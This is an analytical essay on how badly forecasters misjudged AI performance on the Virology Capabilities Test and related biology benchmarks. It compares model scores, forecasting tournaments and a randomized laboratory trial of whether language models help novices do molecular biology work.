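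The abstract's phrase "crossed this performance threshold" fits a model that scored the same as the team or slightly higher, and without a published margin there is no basis for claiming a clear lead. A small lead wouldn't mean much. A team that got 20 of 50 questions right would score 40%, but luck in which questions came up could easily have moved that by seven points either way. SecureBio's later tests average at least ten runs per model, which makes the model scores steadier but doesn't make the human scores any more certain.

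Whether o3 beat the best team or only tied with it makes little difference to the forecasts. By April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored about eight points more than o3 on the same test. So on the strictest reading of the question, models outperformed the team about a year later than on the loosest reading, but still years before 2030.

A model may also have matched the best team before o3 did. FRI names only o3, the highest scorer at the time, but if that team scored well below 44%, o1 might have matched it in December 2024, while respondents were still filling in the survey. April 2025 is best read as the latest date by which a model had matched the team.

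Although o3 matched the best of five teams, 6% of individual virologists outscored it. The likely reason is that each virologist answered a different, tailored set of questions. Someone with a short set in a narrow specialty can, through skill or luck, get a very high score that no team could sustain across a broader set. It's also possible that none of those few virologists was on a team.

SecureBio was involved in every part of this comparison. It built the test and ran the models, FRI worked with it to measure the teams, and its staff co-authored the forecasting study. This isn't a reason to disbelieve the result, and other organisations can check the models' scores by running the same questions. The team score, on which the whole "after 2030" comparison depends, is harder to check because that would require recruiting new teams of virologists.

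### Scores since 2024

Some later scores come from SecureBio, which tests new models itself, sometimes before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. Other scores come from websites that collect results, such as TakeOverBench (*Biological weapons development*) and LLM Stats (*Virology Capabilities Test*). A dash means that the source gives no figure.

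| Model | Released | VCT score | Virologists outscored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | – | 67% | AI Frontiers |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | – | 53% | AI Frontiers |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 89% | AI Frontiers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
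| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 61.0% | – | LLM Stats |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | – | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | tested April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | 100% | SecureBio |

SecureBio's own figures keep rising, but more slowly than at first. The best score in the table rose about ten percentage points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, and then another eight over the next year. On a test of 322 questions, o3 got about 141 right, GPT-5.5 about 167 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 174, so the last gain was six or seven questions.

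One reason for the slowdown may be that the remaining questions are the hardest ones, or the ones where the answer key is doubtful.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every virologist who had taken the test, and GPT-5.5 was the second, with a higher score. So a few individual virologists stayed ahead of the models for up to a year after o3 matched the best team. Once a model has outscored everyone, the percentile can't rise any further, so only the score can show more progress.

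GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Astra is unlikely to know less virology than its predecessor, so 54% is probably a low estimate of what the best models could score by autumn 2026.

### Why the scores do not line up exactly

Grok 4.1 Thinking probably isn't the best model in the table, although its score of 61.0% makes it look well ahead, seven months before GPT-5.6 Sol. LLM Stats ranks no other model on the VCT and describes it as a text benchmark, but most questions in the full test include images. If xAI, the company behind Grok, ran only the 101 questions without images, the score covers less than a third of the test. Five months later, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and reported that its 52.0% was higher than the score of any model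 it had tested before, which would be odd if a public model could score 61% on all 322 questions under the same conditions.

SecureBio reports scores on the full set and the text-only set separately because a model might be good at virology but mediocre at reading images, or the reverse. A developer's score is hard to interpret if the developer doesn't say which set it used.

Even the size of the full set varies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 questions, of which 172 have images. That leaves 107 without images, more than the 101 in SecureBio's original count. So besides losing image questions, the set must have gained text questions, either new ones or image questions converted to text. The difference between 43.8% in one year and 52% in another could therefore partly reflect a change in the questions, and it would help if reports gave the version of the test.

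Who ran the test also matters. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by TakeOverBench, the VCT is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. Companies can therefore run it on their own models, and many do. It comes first in the biology sections of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. Sharing the test is useful because rival companies can be measured the same way. But a company that tests its own model also chooses the settings, and it has commercial reasons to want either a high score, which advertises a capable model, or a low one, which reassures regulators.

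The way refusals are counted can change which of two models ranks higher, most clearly on World Class Bio, another SecureBio test. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 57.2% of the questions it attempted, ahead of the pre-release GPT-5.5, at 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions. If refusals count as wrong answers, it got about 48% of the whole test right (0.572 × 0.84). GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9%, so by the same method its score would be at least about 51%, ahead of GPT-5.4.

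This matters less on the VCT, where the pre-release GPT-5.5 refused nothing. OpenAI had also switched off its biological content filters for SecureBio's tests of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

Settings and tools also affect scores. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" thinking setting, which lets the model use a lot of computation on each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots results at different levels of effort, because a single score doesn't show how much work went into it. The 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a run without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model work as an agent, using tools and working in steps. The score may be different with such software.

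SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 suggest how large these effects can be. In April 2026 the pre-release version scored 53.2% on World Class Bio. SecureBio later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%, roughly six points above its pre-release score. The final version may have been better than the pre-release one, or SecureBio may have used different settings or treated refusals differently. Six points is more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the VCT, so I would not read much into differences of two or three points between models.

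Changes of a few points don't affect the broad result, because the best models score more than twice the virologists' average of 22.1%.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model itself, so anyone can download, run and alter it. A company can add filters to a model that runs on its own computers, but not to copies that other people have downloaded.

In April 2026, SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight and closed models, and GPT-5.5 had the highest VCT score. So no open-weight model that SecureBio had tested by then had reached 52% on the full test. Open-weight models may still have outscored the virology teams, since a model could be several points behind GPT-5.5 and still ahead of o3.

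Results for Reflection's Beam, an open-weight model, suggest that the gap is not large. Reflection places Beam among the highest performers on the text-only questions. This is weaker evidence than SecureBio's comparisons, because the company is reporting on its own model and the result excludes questions with pictures. Reflection also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across types of harm, and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures offer limited reassurance for an open-weight model, because people who download it can retrain it.

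### SecureBio's other tests

SecureBio has three other knowledge tests, which it does not publish, and the results on them make it unlikely that models do well on the VCT for reasons peculiar to that test. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers the everyday methods of a molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on the pathogens that a panel of experts considered most open to misuse. Both follow the VCT's design but have no images. World Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and test-takers must write their own answers.

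| Test | GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | – |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four tests, and the pre-release GPT-5.5 did so with one exception. On every test except the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Sol also beat every model SecureBio had tested before.

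GPT-5.5 was the first model to outscore every virologist on the VCT. Earlier OpenAI models had already outscored all the experts on the other three tests. One possible reason the VCT took longer is that it is the only one with images.

The pathogen test deserves the most attention because the VCT leaves out the most hazardous material. GPT-5.5 scored higher on the pathogen test than on the VCT. This may be partly because the pathogen test has no images, and scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that models are good at general virology but weak on the pathogens that matter most. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions but scored even higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest.

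Models also outscored experts on older and easier tests. AI Frontiers reported that o1 scored around 87% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests theory, against an expert baseline of 60%.

### The long-form questions

FRI judged that models had probably also met its milestone on long-form biorisk questions, but on less evidence. Neither its summary nor its memo for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives a score. To confirm the judgement, someone would need to run a model on the evaluation described to respondents and compare the result with the level FRI specified.

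Later results support the guess but don't settle it. Of SecureBio's tests, World Class Bio is the closest to FRI's, since it requires written answers and graders mark them against a list of things an answer must and must not contain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, above every expert, which would be surprising if models were weak at written answers. But World Class Bio tests rare biological knowledge, while FRI's questions were about biological threats, which a model may refuse to answer.

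OpenAI now treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in biological and chemical risk under its own safety framework. A company can make this classification as a precaution when deciding which safeguards to apply, so the classification does not replace a score on the long-form questions.

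## How large the forecasting error was and what explains it

The median forecast was that AI would match the best virology team after 2030, but o3 did so in April 2025. If "after 2030" means January 2031 or later, the forecast was at least five years and eight months too late. FRI stopped collecting answers in February 2025, about two months before o3's result, when most respondents thought the capability was about six years away.

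The true error is probably larger. If the median forecast was 2035, it was almost ten years too late. A model had matched the team by April 2025 but may have done so earlier, which would make the error larger still.

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times each on eight biology benchmarks. The best score on the text-only VCT questions rose gradually over that period, to more than four times its starting level. By the end, o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists, so the best model of late 2022 must have scored less than half as well as they did. Because scores were rising, the date on which a model passes a human threshold depends on how high the threshold is and when someone runs the test.

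The human baseline is also open to dispute. In 2026 FRI announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that FRI had compared improving models with a human baseline from a single exercise in 2024. Other virology teams might likewise have set a higher baseline, but even if it had been 52%, the median forecast of January 2031 would have been more than four years late.

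### Scoring a range of dates

Measuring error as the gap between the median and the outcome uses only one number from each forecaster. Quantile scoring also credits forecasters who allowed for an early result.

Each forecaster gives several dates, called quantiles. The 10% point is the date by which they see a 10% chance that the event will have happened, the 50% point is their median, and the 90% point is the date by which they are nearly sure. Call the chance a, the forecaster's date for it q, and the actual date y. The loss for that point is:

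- a × (y − q) if the event comes at or after the forecast date
- (1 − a) × (q − y) if the event comes before it

The losses for all the points add up to a total, and a lower total is better.

Take two invented forecasters and an outcome of 2025.3, which is roughly April 2025.

| Point | First forecaster | Loss | Second forecaster | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53 | 2025 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
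| 50% | 2031 | 0.5 × 5.7 = 2.85 | 2027 | 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.85 |
| 90% | 2040 | 0.1 × 14.7 = 1.47 | 2032 | 0.1 × 6.7 = 0.67 |
| Total | | 5.85 | | 1.55 |

The second forecaster's median was also too late, by 1.7 years, but the total loss is about a quarter of the first forecaster's.

Because of the uneven weights, forecasters should expect the smallest penalty when they report the dates they believe in. Suppose a forecaster moves their 10% point a day later. This adds 0.9 of a day to the penalty if the event comes before that point and subtracts 0.1 of a day if it comes after. The expected increase and decrease balance when the chance of the event coming before the reported point is exactly 10%.

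A third forecaster with points of 2025, 2031 and 2040 has the same median as the first but a loss of only 4.35, because they allowed for an early result. Moving this forecaster's last date from 2040 to 2060 would raise the loss to 6.35, more than the first forecaster's, so a wider range doesn't by itself lower the loss. The S-score, which Parry and colleagues used in their survey about the laboratory trial, is another scoring rule for quantile forecasts.

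### What respondents knew about current models

The Forecasting Research Institute announced the result under the heading "Experts are underestimating current LLM capabilities". On this reading, the respondents' main mistake was to underestimate how close AI already was to a virologist's level, so even a sensible guess about the speed of progress would have given too late a date.

The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. The virologists SecureBio asked expected large gains from a model as good as themselves, yet none used language models at work. Gemini 1.5 Pro was already available, so the model they described as a future convenience probably already existed. SecureBio calls this evidence anecdotal, and the virologists it asked are not known to have been among FRI's respondents.

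SecureBio's own staff had not expected the result either. They set out to learn whether models could match virologists and found that models had begun to outperform them a year earlier. The staff tested AI systems for a living and were still surprised, so ordinary familiarity with chatbots would not have been enough to get the date right without a test.

Reading the research would not have helped the forecasters much. Peppin and colleagues described the main studies available in December 2024, when the survey opened. In one, from 2023, small groups of students without scientific training used language models to plan a hypothetical attack, with no comparison group. In the other, RAND, a research organisation, randomly assigned groups drawn from 45 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Groups with a model did not produce significantly higher-scoring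 plans. A biosecurity expert could reasonably have concluded from the RAND study, the better designed of the two, that models added little. But it tested planning and did not measure how well a model could explain a failed experiment.

### Overrating the virologists

Respondents may also have expected too much of the best team.

Suppose a respondent expected the best team to score 80%. The best VCT score that SecureBio had measured rose by about eight points in the year after o3 and stood at about 54% in June 2026. At that rate, models would reach 80% in the second half of 2029. Progress often slows near the top of a test, so a forecast of 2031 would look reasonable. This respondent could have predicted AI scores almost perfectly and still been wrong by nearly six years on FRI's question.

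There is some evidence that people overrate experts on problems of this kind. SecureBio had seen the questions and still expected virologists to do better than they did. In the later laboratory trial, forecasters also overestimated how well people would do without AI, and virologists overestimated the most. But the participants in that trial were novices, so it is weaker evidence about how virologists rate their peers.

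FRI's summaries do not include the score respondents expected from the top team, so the size of this effect is unknown. A better survey would have respondents estimate the team's score and, separately, when a model would first reach 30%, 45% and 60%. A score estimate that was too high would show that a respondent had overrated the virologists, while dates that were too late would show that they had underrated the models.

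### Why the superforecasters' error matters

The biologists' expertise can't be the whole cause of the error, because the 22 superforecasters also expected the capabilities in the 2030s, and they had no training in biology and no professional pride at stake. Expertise may still have contributed. People who have spent years learning to interpret failed experiments may find it hard to believe that a chatbot could do the same, and may dislike the idea.

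These results do not show that expertise made no difference. The superforecasters may have read what biologists had written, deferred to it and so repeated their error. The two groups may also have been wrong for different reasons. Williams pointed out that superforecasters had earned their reputation largely on short-run questions, and it was unclear whether they would be as accurate on longer-run ones. Predicting when AI will reach a given capability is also very different from answering the geopolitical questions on which FRI's 22 superforecasters had done well.

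Neither group had a published score for the models or the teams, and knowledge of virology or general forecasting skill could not supply one. An AI researcher might have guessed the models' score more accurately than either group, and FRI's other projects give some idea of how much that would have helped.

### The tournament's record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's first large project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, also asked about nearer events. The published count of participants is 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred. Three concerned performance on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exams from high school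 to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was an AI system's gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
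| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters. On the AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so knowing the field helped, but not enough to make their forecasts accurate. Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, which suggests that the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on other subjects.

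Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI explains that many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which simple rules predict well. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. Respondents in the VCT survey had no published trend to extend.

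Forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores go back to at least 2021, when Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on the platform Hypermind (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. According to a tournament participant who cited the experiment, they predicted 12.7% on MATH for the first year, and the result was 50.3%. Most of the gain came from a single model, Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%.

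Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for 2023 and did fairly well. His forecast was slightly too optimistic for MATH, where the result fell at his 41st percentile, and slightly too cautious for MMLU, where it fell at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed the MMLU result by a wide margin, and he judged that the tournament's superforecasters were also too cautious. He thinks experts improved partly because they now had to write down numbers, with a small reward for accuracy, instead of giving opinions in hallway conversations.

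*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers in the experiment became better calibrated in the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. This matches FRI's table, but there is very little evidence for it. Steinhardt, one of those researchers, graded his own forecasts and warns that he had only two results to judge by.

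### What a panel of AI experts expected

FRI has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Its forecasts show whether people who follow AI closely make the same mistake as the biologists FRI surveyed.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. As with the VCT, the result came years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

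The miss looks smaller when counted in problems, as a reader's comment under the post shows. The set had only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. At the time of the survey, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the experts were off by about three. That is still a clear underestimate, but with so few problems, solving one or two more can raise the percentage a lot.

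The forecasts the panel made in spring 2026 turned out too cautious for a different reason. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes forecasts of the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, maintains the measure. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

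Nobody can score these forecasts until the year is over, and they could still prove close if the record rises only slightly. But the panel expected the doubling to take about eight months, and it took less than three weeks. These respondents knew the starting value and many of them worked in AI, so a lack of information about current models can't explain every underestimate, though it probably explains part of the virology one.

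The panel's two groups also reversed their order on one question, with superforecasters expecting faster progress than experts. The median superforecaster predicted that a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate in 2028, while the median expert predicted 2030. This result would be unlikely if superforecasters were always conservative about AI.

### Forecasts that were close or too fast

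People do not always underestimate AI. Around the time of FRI's biology survey, 421 people forecast the values of several AI measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
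| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition problems | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, and one was seven points too high. Some forecasters who guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified had reasoned that developers were working hard to improve that score.

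These participants did better than FRI's biologists, and any of several differences between the groups could explain why. Most of the participants had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were also forecasting only one year ahead, and the survey form gave them the best current score on each benchmark.

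Epoch AI has a little evidence that enthusiasm was not the main cause. Participants who expected such machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Those with longer timelines did very slightly better, though not significantly so in statistical terms. Even the sceptics in this group were optimistic by most people's standards, so the comparison doesn't show how doubtful biologists would have done with the same starting scores.

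The Cybench forecasts offer the best clue to how an unfamiliar test affects forecasters. Some participants who explained their answers had focused on how hard they expected the benchmark to be instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test. The first mistake would be even easier to make with the VCT, which was new, had no public trend, and was designed to be hard. Unfamiliarity alone should scatter forecasts in both directions. Forecasts would be consistently late only if people assumed that high scores on a hard test were far off. The Cybench answers suggest that some people assume this, but nobody has shown that FRI's respondents did.

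Respondents to the same survey estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median estimate was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expertise, and it sees a similar pattern in FRI's biology study. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the VCT measured what a model knows and the rating concerns what a person can do with it. The miss was also mild, since an event with a 30% chance happens nearly a third of the time.

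The participants in FRI's 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about climate technology, so forecasters do not underestimate technology in general. FRI reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters' because they expected more progress, though the same tendency helped them on AI.

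Forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks, though unevenly, and this tendency describes the VCT error better than it explains it. The most likely explanation is that respondents started out underestimating what models could do and overestimating what virologists could do. Both mistakes pushed the forecast date later, but the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributed to the error of five or more years.

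### One resolved question

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. If a respondent gave a 10% chance to a model matching the top team in 2025 and one did, we can't tell from that one case whether the respondent judged poorly, because even a perfect forecaster will sometimes give a low chance to something that happens.

Forecasts of more events would show whether the forecasters were poorly calibrated. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave a 10% chance to each of twenty unrelated events, two would happen on average, and the chance of six or more happening would be only about 1%. Asking more people about one event doesn't provide the same evidence. FRI's 68 respondents all forecast the same event, and nearly all of them were wrong when it happened early.

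The VCT question was also one of thirteen, and it became famous because the answer was surprising. If respondents had given each of the thirteen capabilities a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2025, and the capabilities were unrelated, the chance of at least one arriving would have been about 75% (1 − 0.9¹³). But the capabilities are related, and respondents probably gave the hardest ones much less than 10%. Still, judging the respondents fairly would require counting the capabilities that did not arrive.

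Checking forecasts early creates a further bias. A forecast of 2034 can be proven too late as early as 2025, but it can't be proven right until 2034. When most of a group's dates lie in the 2030s, nearly all the errors found in the first few years will be forecasts that were too slow. The tournament's benchmark questions don't have this problem, because participants predicted the score in a fixed year and could have missed in either direction.

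The tournament's AI questions were not independent. The same broad improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so someone who misjudged that improvement would miss all four. The results are therefore closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to four. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000, but this exaggerates how poorly calibrated they were.

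A single result is still some evidence of how well calibrated the respondents were. Someone who thought it equally likely that they were well calibrated or that they gave 10% to events whose real chance was 50% should favour the second view by five to one after one event given 10% happens. The VCT result should lower confidence in the group's other dates, especially for what models can do at a computer, but it doesn't show how much to correct them.

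Small samples are a common obstacle in studies of expert forecasting. *Short-term leprosy forecasting from an expert opinion survey* compared specialists' predictions of case numbers with those of statistical methods. The specialists and the statistical methods performed about equally, but there were too few forecasts to test formally which were more skilful.

Forecasters can also improve with repetition. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about COVID-19, notes that overconfidence depends on how often people get feedback, and that weather forecasters, who get it constantly, are particularly well calibrated. Virologists asked when AI will gain a capability have had almost no such feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine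 learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Keeping a separate record for biologists as well would show within a couple of years whether the VCT error was typical of them.

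## The laboratory trial in which forecasters overestimated the models

FRI's forecasters for the laboratory trial made the opposite error, expecting language models to help novices more than the models did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares the gap between digital tests and laboratory work to that between memorising a driver's manual and driving well.

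### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

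Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and they blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. The virus was a type that does not cause disease. The main measure was whether a participant finished all three "core" tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) within the eight weeks. Staff judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

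The group with model access could use any model offered by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including o3, which had matched the best virology team. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so blocked answers probably explain little of the result.

AI companies helped fund the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, and they would benefit from a finding that models add little. Still, there was little room for anyone to bias the result. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered the trial before participants started work and fixed their statistical analysis before they knew who was in which group.

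### The results

Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three core tasks, and so did four of the 77 people with models.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

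More people succeeded with models than without at every task except molecular cloning. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for cell culture came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at cell culture with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. People with models also reached the cell culture goal about six days sooner.

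Hong and colleagues then split the work into 22 smaller steps. The group with models was ahead on 21 of them and behind only on the last step of molecular cloning. Models seem to have helped people start a task and get partway through it, but not to have helped more of them finish all three tasks.

The main result depends on only nine people, who finished all three core tasks. Between 5% and 7% of each group did so. If success at one task were independent of success at the others, the share would have been about 1% without models and 2% with them, so a few able people must have tended to succeed at everything. One or two more such people in either group would have changed the headline figures considerably, as Active Site acknowledges.

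### What nine successes can show

The researchers had planned for far more successes. They sized the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. A trial of 150 people would detect a gap that large nine times out of ten.

With five successes in the internet group, the trial could detect only a very large effect. For the difference to be statistically significant on the researchers' test, at least 13 of the 77 people with models (17%) would have had to finish. That is more than two and a half times the rate without models.

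The trial is fairly good evidence against a huge benefit from models but very weak evidence against a modest one. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17.5%.

The researchers fitted a Bayesian statistical model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. A figure of 1 would mean no effect, so the range runs from a moderate reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

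The estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, even though fewer people finished them with models than without. The calculation also uses results from the individual tasks, where models mostly seemed to help. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one chosen in advance. It still gives the best single estimate of how much the models helped.

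### What the forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each trial group would finish the core tasks. The table compares their median answers with the researchers' planning assumption and the actual result. The last column divides the completion rate with models by the rate without them.

| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
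|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The 27% figure is the share of people forecasters expected to succeed with language models, although FRI's summary presents it as the expected improvement in performance. Forecasters expected models to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, an increase of 15 percentage points, or slightly more than a doubling.

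Chance doesn't explain how far off these forecasts were. By the researchers' method for calculating error margins, four successes out of 77 are compatible with an underlying success rate of up to about 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was too high. The forecasts for the internet group were more consistent with the results. Five successes out of 76 are compatible with a rate of up to about 14%, and only the virologists' 30% was clearly above that.

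Much of the error came from overestimating novices in general, with or without models. If the forecasters had known that 6.6% would succeed without models, and had still expected models to multiply that rate by 2.25, they would have predicted about 15% with models instead of 27%. By this calculation, a little over half of their 22-point error came from misjudging the novices and the rest from misjudging the models.

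The virologists' error came almost entirely from misjudging how often novices would succeed without the models. If they had started from the actual rate and applied their own expected ratio of 1.3, they would have predicted about 9% success with the models. Their forecasts were the worst of the three groups, but their ratio was the closest to the Bayesian estimate of how much the models helped. These ratios come from group medians, so individual virologists may have expected quite different gains.

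Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy because the groups were small. None of the comparisons they tested was statistically significant. The closest was for the trial group with models, where virologists expected 40% and everyone else expected 20% (p = 0.065). The researchers also redrew their sample at random many times, and in just over three-quarters of the redraws, superforecasters had the lowest forecasts, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists.

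The researchers ranked the forecasters by their scores on the 12 questions with known answers. Ten of the best 15 were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. None was a virologist, though chance alone would have put about three virologists in that group. People who know how to do laboratory work may find it harder to imagine how badly a beginner will do it.

The people who ran the trial made a similar mistake, despite expert advice and pilot tests. Hong and colleagues add that, on average, social science forecasters also overestimate the effects of experiments. So the forecasters' error may have had less to do with AI than with a general habit of expecting interventions to work.

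### Written answers and hands-on work

The simplest explanation for the two opposite errors is that models are good at answering written questions about experiments but can't help much with the manual skill needed to carry them out.

Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a tool, which is hard to convey in text.

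Studies that stop at the written stage have found much larger gains. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol that a group with only the internet had (with a margin of 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, those odds would mean about 34% of the model group did. That success rate is 3.4 times as high, rather than 4.7, but the gain is still far bigger than any in Active Site's trial.

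*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is a closer comparison because its novices had access to much the same models as the people in the trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On its computer-based tasks, the models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16. The age of the models therefore can't explain why novices gained so much on these tasks and so little in the laboratory. However, the study was small, with ten people taking the short-answer tests and 47 others doing the programming tasks, usually one each.

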